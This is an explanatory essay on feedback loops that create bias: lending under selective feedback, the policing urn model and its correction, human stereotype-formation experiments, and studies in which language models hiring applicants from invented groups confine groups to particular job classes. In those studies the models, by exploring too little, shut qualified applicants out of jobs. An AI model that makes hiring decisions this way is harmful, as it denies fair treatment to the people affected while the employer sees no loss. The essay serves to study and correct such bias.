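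This kind of loop would be the hardest to undo. A developer can discard generated pictures or restore a group's weight in the data, but people who have already changed their minds would give the new bias as their honest opinion in a survey.

### Evidence from deployed systems

The complete loops in these experiments all ran in simulations or in the laboratory. Researchers have observed some of the individual steps in deployed systems. For example, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that voice assistants from Amazon and Google understood non-native speakers less well than native ones, but they only suppose that this drives non-native speakers away and makes the next model worse for them.

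Developers have taken the reuse of generated text seriously for years. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking their translation system's output because they feared it would end up in their own training data. The precaution shows that a model's output can return to its developer as training data, but not that this made any bias worse.

Wyllie and colleagues give an older example from outside machine learning. In the 1930s, a US government agency drew maps that marked Black and Jewish neighbourhoods as poor risks for housing loans. Banks and officials probably used the maps to decide where to lend, which held back home ownership in those neighbourhoods and widened the wealth gap that later lenders would see. Predictive policing is a more recent example, but its feedback is selective because officers record crime mainly where the system sends them.

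To measure the feedback loop that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, a company would need to record each group's errors and departures over several rounds of retraining. It would also need to rule out other reasons for leaving, such as a cheaper competitor, which it could do by giving a better model to a random half of the badly served group and checking whether more of them stayed than in the other half. A company that does not know which groups its users belong to cannot run this test, and its average loss may be falling while one of those groups leaves.

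## Bias from learning only about the options chosen

A bank finds out whether applicants would repay a loan only if it lends to them. Similarly, employers see the work of the people they hire but not what the others could have done. Learning the outcome only of the chosen option is called selective feedback. With selective feedback, a run of bad luck can create a bias even if the same people keep applying and the training data contains no stereotypes.

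### Why some wrong impressions last

Suppose a bank tests each new group of customers with five loans, and lending to a group is profitable if at least 80 per cent of its members repay. In one group, 90 per cent would repay. There is still an 8 per cent chance that two or more of the first five borrowers default, in which case the bank stops lending to the group. Its estimate of the group's repayment rate then stays at 60 per cent or lower, because it makes no further loans that could correct the estimate.

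In another group, only 60 per cent would repay. There is also an 8 per cent chance that the first five borrowers all repay, which makes the group look excellent. But the bank then keeps lending to the group and soon sees the defaults. It therefore tends to correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. The bank cannot see this problem in its records, because they cover only the loans it made.

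The bank could discover its mistake about the reliable group by lending to a few more of its members. Trying an option to learn about it is called exploring, and choosing the one that has done best so far is called exploiting. Exploring could lose the bank money, because its bad impression might have been correct. Computer scientists study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the situation of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds.

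### The policing urn

Police records are also selective, because officers discover crime only where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. A city has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day, the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

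Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of days in either district. If the first crime found is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black. The officer now patrols A on two days out of three, so the next recorded crime is twice as likely to come from A as from B. The split of patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on chance early on. With n red and m black balls at the start, A's final share of the patrols follows a Beta(n, m) distribution. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a 20 per cent chance that one district gets more than 90 per cent of the patrols in the long run.

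A longer history reduces the effect of chance but preserves any imbalance already in the records. If the urn starts with 600 red balls and 400 black ones, A's share will very probably settle between 57 and 63 per cent, even though the two districts have the same amount of crime.

If the true rates differ at all, the split no longer settles between the two extremes. Ensign and colleagues proved that with rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B's share of the patrols tends to 100 per cent, whereas an allocation in proportion to crime would give it 52 per cent. However, the proof concerns the very long run. If both colours started level and grew at their average rates, the number of red balls would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before the split reached 90 to 10. The split shifts much faster when the rates are further apart or when the system forgets old incidents.

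The researchers simulated a case with both features, using Lum and Isaac's earlier estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded incidents had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 a day, so the first should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. Each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first district came to receive all the patrols.

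Residents also report crimes, and they can do so wherever the officer is. Such reports weaken the loop. The formula from Ensign and colleagues gives these long-run splits for the two Oakland districts, if residents report crimes at the true rates:

| Weight given to incidents that officers discover | First district's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

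The distortion is small when residents' reports get half of the weight and severe when crimes that officers find get nearly all of it. It should therefore vary by type of crime, since a burglary has a victim who can report it and drug use usually does not.

### Discounting what patrols were likely to find

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the incidents officers discover. The more often officers patrol a district, the larger the share of its incidents the system discards. If officers patrol A on 90 per cent of days, the system discards 90 per cent of the incidents they find there and 10 per cent of those they find in B.

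Suppose the true rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. Officers spend 900 of 1,000 days in A and find 90 crimes, and spend the other 100 in B and find 11. The raw records show about eight times as many crimes in A. After the correction, 9 crimes remain for A and 9.9 for B, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11. Survey researchers use the same principle when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview. Residents' reports don't need a correction of this kind, because they do not depend on where the officers went.

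The correction works on the data, so a police force could apply it without changing the prediction software. Ensign and colleagues tested it in 300 simulations of a year in Oakland, using PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes, each of which raises the chance of another nearby. The split of patrols varied wildly between runs without the correction, but fluctuated around the correct value with it, though still noisily.

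All of this assumes that officers find crime at its true rate in both districts. If they search more people in one district, they will find more of its crime, and the correction will not remove the excess. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail in this case.

Police in Los Angeles and other American cities were using PredPol at the time, but the evidence for a runaway loop comes from mathematics and simulations. Neither Ensign and colleagues nor Lum and Isaac tracked patrols and records over years of real use. A police force could test for the loop by sending some patrols to randomly chosen areas and comparing what those officers find with what the software predicted.

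### How people form impressions of equal groups

Psychologists have shown in experiments that people can form false impressions in much the same way. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) begins with a simulated decision-maker who repeatedly picks a helper from one of four groups. The decision-maker uses Thompson sampling, a standard strategy for bandit problems. For each group, it keeps a distribution of plausible success rates. It draws one rate from each distribution and picks the group with the highest draw.

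The decision-maker initially expects every group to succeed half of the time. If one group succeeds once, its estimate rises to 67 per cent, and after a second success to 75 per cent. The other estimates stay at 50 per cent, although the true rate is 90 per cent for every group. If one group has succeeded n times in a row and the other three are untried, the chance of picking that group again is (n + 1) / (n + 4). This is 25 per cent at the start, 50 per cent after two successes and 79 per cent after ten. The strategy is sensible for someone who wants as many successes as possible, but it leaves the other groups underrated.

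The researchers then had people play a game set in the fictional Toma City, whose inhabitants belong to four groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. In each of 40 rounds, players chose a partner for a small business and earned a cent if the partner helped. Partners from every group helped 90 per cent of the time. Afterwards, players estimated how many times out of 100 each group would help. The table shows averages from a second experiment with 2,005 people.

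| How people met the groups | Best-rated group | Second | Third | Worst-rated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program chose partners at random | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 |
| They chose partners themselves | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 |
| They watched another player's choices and results | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 |

Sorting each person's estimates before averaging them turns random variation into a difference, so the ranking itself produces some of each gap. This may explain much of the 22-point gap in the random condition. Choosing partners widened the gap to 32 points. People who only watched someone else's choices and results formed slightly more uneven impressions than those who chose, so a feeling of control cannot explain the wider gap. The lopsided sample is the more likely cause.

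In a later version of the game, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, had players hire members of invented groups for 20 real occupations that differ in how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Players generalised between similar jobs. One who had a bad experience with an Aima doctor might avoid hiring an Aima vet, and one who had hired a good Reku caretaker might also hire Rekus as cashiers. Many ended up with a divided city and matching stereotypes, in which one group might be seen as competent but cold and another as warm but incompetent. These stereotypes varied along the same two main dimensions as real ones.

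In a further experiment with 807 people, the researchers reduced what players stood to lose by exploring. They paid some players a bonus for variety, made success rarer for others, and made two of the groups unavailable most of the time for a third set. All three changes made hiring much more varied than in a control group and, to a lesser extent, made players' impressions of the groups more alike.

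### Language models in the hiring game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the hiring game to language models. They asked each model to help the mayor of Toma City fill 40 positions. A Tufa, an Aima, a Reku and a Weki applied for each position, and the model had no other information about them. After each choice, the researchers told the model whether the person it had chosen was a good fit. Every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of being one. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each model and type of prompt.

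They sorted the jobs into four classes by warmth and competence, such as doctors and teachers in one class and caretakers and cashiers in another. The stratification index measures how far each group is confined to particular classes. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires in the four classes, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄),

which is 2 for an even spread and 0 if all the hires are in one class. The index is

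2 − (the average H across the groups),

averaged over all runs. If every group had seven of its ten hires in one class and one in each of the others, the index would be 0.64. With nine in one class and one in another, it would be 1.53. Random assignment does not score exactly zero, because ten random hires are rarely spread evenly.

| Decision-maker | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
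| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

These were leading models in 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them. All the models divided the groups more sharply than people did. They also did so when placing refugees in Canadian cities (1.13 on average) or conscripts in military camps (1.26).

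Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias arises during each run and does not come from the training data. Their main evidence is that the same group ended up in different jobs in different runs. They used an index from 0 (no variation) to 1 to measure how much a group's mix of jobs varied between runs. Models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. The researchers also asked models to fill single positions with no history and pooled 400 answers for each model. The index for these answers was between 0.03 and 0.23, below the 0.25 for random assignment.

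That comparison is too lenient, because chance matters much less in 400 decisions than in 40. If a model picked the four groups about equally often, 400 random choices would give an index of only about 0.02. Some models therefore probably had slight preferences from the start. Claude Sonnet 4 without step-by-step reasoning had the highest score with no history, 0.23, and also varied the least between runs, at 0.30. Such preferences are far too weak to explain indexes of 1.4 or 1.8.

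The conclusion does not apply to real groups. When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented names with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and used jobs stereotypically associated with each, two models still divided the groups sharply. But the pattern varied much less between runs (0.14 to 0.30), so the divisions came mostly from stereotypes already in the models.

### Why newer models did worse

Within each family, newer and larger models divided the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on BBQ, the benchmark on which GPT-4 nearly always avoided guessing from stereotypes, tended to do worse in the hiring game. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models rely more on past results, so one Tufa's success as a doctor is more likely to lead them to hire another.

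This is plausible, but a low index doesn't prove that a model is fair, because the index measures whether groups do different kinds of work, not how many jobs each group gets. A model that gave all 40 jobs to Tufas would score zero. Some older models may have scored low because they ignored the results or kept naming the same group.

### What reduced the division

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, hardly helped. At a temperature of 1.5, only one of four models improved significantly, and its index was still 0.91. This is probably because the models were already nearly certain. If a model gives one answer a probability of 99 per cent and another 1 per cent, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the first only to about 96 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning usually reduced the index, but often not by a statistically significant amount.

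More information about the applicants helped more. In the refugee task, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. Real employers usually know much more about an applicant than their group, so the basic game probably exaggerates how sharply a model would divide real applicants.

Asking models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, had mixed effects. The most effective change was a bonus for variety, which the prompt described as part of the model's earnings. For each hire, the bonus was

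1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in the same class of jobs).

With this bonus, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below random assignment and below people who had the same incentive. The size of the effect is not surprising, because hiring from an untried group earns a bonus of 1, whereas a fourth hire from a familiar group earns 0.25. The difference of 0.75 is worth nearly as much as a successful hire, so the goal now rewards spreading hires evenly. The experiment shows that models follow a stated goal, but not that they have become more curious about untried groups.

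In a version of the game where each group really was suited to one class of jobs, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires. An employer would need to know whether the groups differed before deciding to use the bonus, but selective feedback makes this hard to find out.

### Whether the models made a mistake

If every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success, any way of filling 40 jobs leads to 36 good hires on average. A model that gives every medical job to Tufas therefore does as well as one that hires at random, and it has made no error by the goal in the prompt. But it would be wrong if it inferred that Tufas are better doctors than Wekis, because it has hardly tried Wekis in medical jobs. The people who played the game made this error in their ratings.

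To test whether the models' behaviour was more than harmless habit, Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10 per cent for everyone, so that most hires failed and a model had reason to try other groups. The division usually became weaker, but only two combinations of model and prompt scored below random assignment. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. A high success rate therefore explains only part of the behaviour.

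They also gave the groups different success rates. For each class of jobs, one group succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the others 85, 80 and 75 per cent. After 40 rounds, two models named the best group for a job only 26.3 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. But 40 rounds provide little data, because 40 hires spread over four groups and four classes leave two or three for each combination. Even a manager who tried every group equally often in each class and then picked the one with the best record would be right only about a third of the time. With 80 rounds, that manager would be right about 39 per cent of the time, while the models stayed at 26.2 per cent. This lack of improvement is better evidence that the models explored too little than their low accuracy after 40 rounds.

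### Who is harmed

This bias harms the applicants. A Weki who would make a good doctor has a one-in-four chance of the job if the model hires at random, and almost none once it has learned to prefer Tufas, though the applicant's ability is the same in both cases. The employer loses nothing and so has no reason to notice. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske describe the same conflict in people, whose choices benefited the decision-maker but harmed society. If some groups get only badly paid jobs, onlookers may also conclude that those groups are fit for nothing else.

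This bias is more serious when different employers make the same choices. If each employer's system learned separately, one might settle on Tufas for medical jobs and another on Wekis, and a rejected applicant could try elsewhere. Suppose each of ten employers has a 50 per cent chance of rejecting a qualified applicant. If their decisions are independent, about one qualified applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten, compared with half if they all use the same system with the same memory.

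Models are more likely to share biases from training than biases they pick up by chance. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared hiring decisions by models from ten providers. Post-trained models were better than their pretrained versions at selecting applicants by qualifications such as education and experience, but 3.6 per cent less likely to hire older workers. Because the models shared this bias, it increased inequality in systemic exclusion, where the same people are rejected across the labour market. Rates of such exclusion ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups. A bias that emerged during use could have similar effects if many employers relied on one system that remembered past hires.

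### Bias that emerges between agents

A group of models can also develop a preference that its members do not show when tested alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five turns, and the prompt did not mention that the agent belonged to a group. Whole groups still came to agree on one name, within about 15 rounds for most models.

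If agents had no preferences, each name should win equally often. With the letters Q and M, agents of Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first turn, not significantly different from half. Yet M won all 40 group runs with this pair, according to the preprint of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). "Alice" also beat "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F beat J in only 24 of 40, which could easily be chance.

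Ashery and colleagues traced the preference for M through the first few turns. The agents still showed no overall preference on the second turn, but on the third they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time because of how they reacted to failure. After two mismatches, agents that had played M and then Q returned to M 84.8 per cent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. M therefore appeared in more of the later successes, and agents nearly always repeated a name that had just succeeded.

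It is therefore slightly misleading to say that no single agent had this bias. Each agent did favour M, but only after certain experiences, so a test without any history could not detect the preference. The interactions produced those experiences and then turned a modest preference into complete agreement.

The agents chose between letters and first names, not between groups of people, and each population consisted of copies of one model. Ashery and colleagues leave conventions about gender and race to future research. But their result shows a weakness in the usual bias tests, in which a model answers each question with no history. They recommend testing agents in groups as well. Developers could also give a single agent many histories and check whether swapping the names in a history swaps its answers. This check would have revealed the preference for M without running a whole population.
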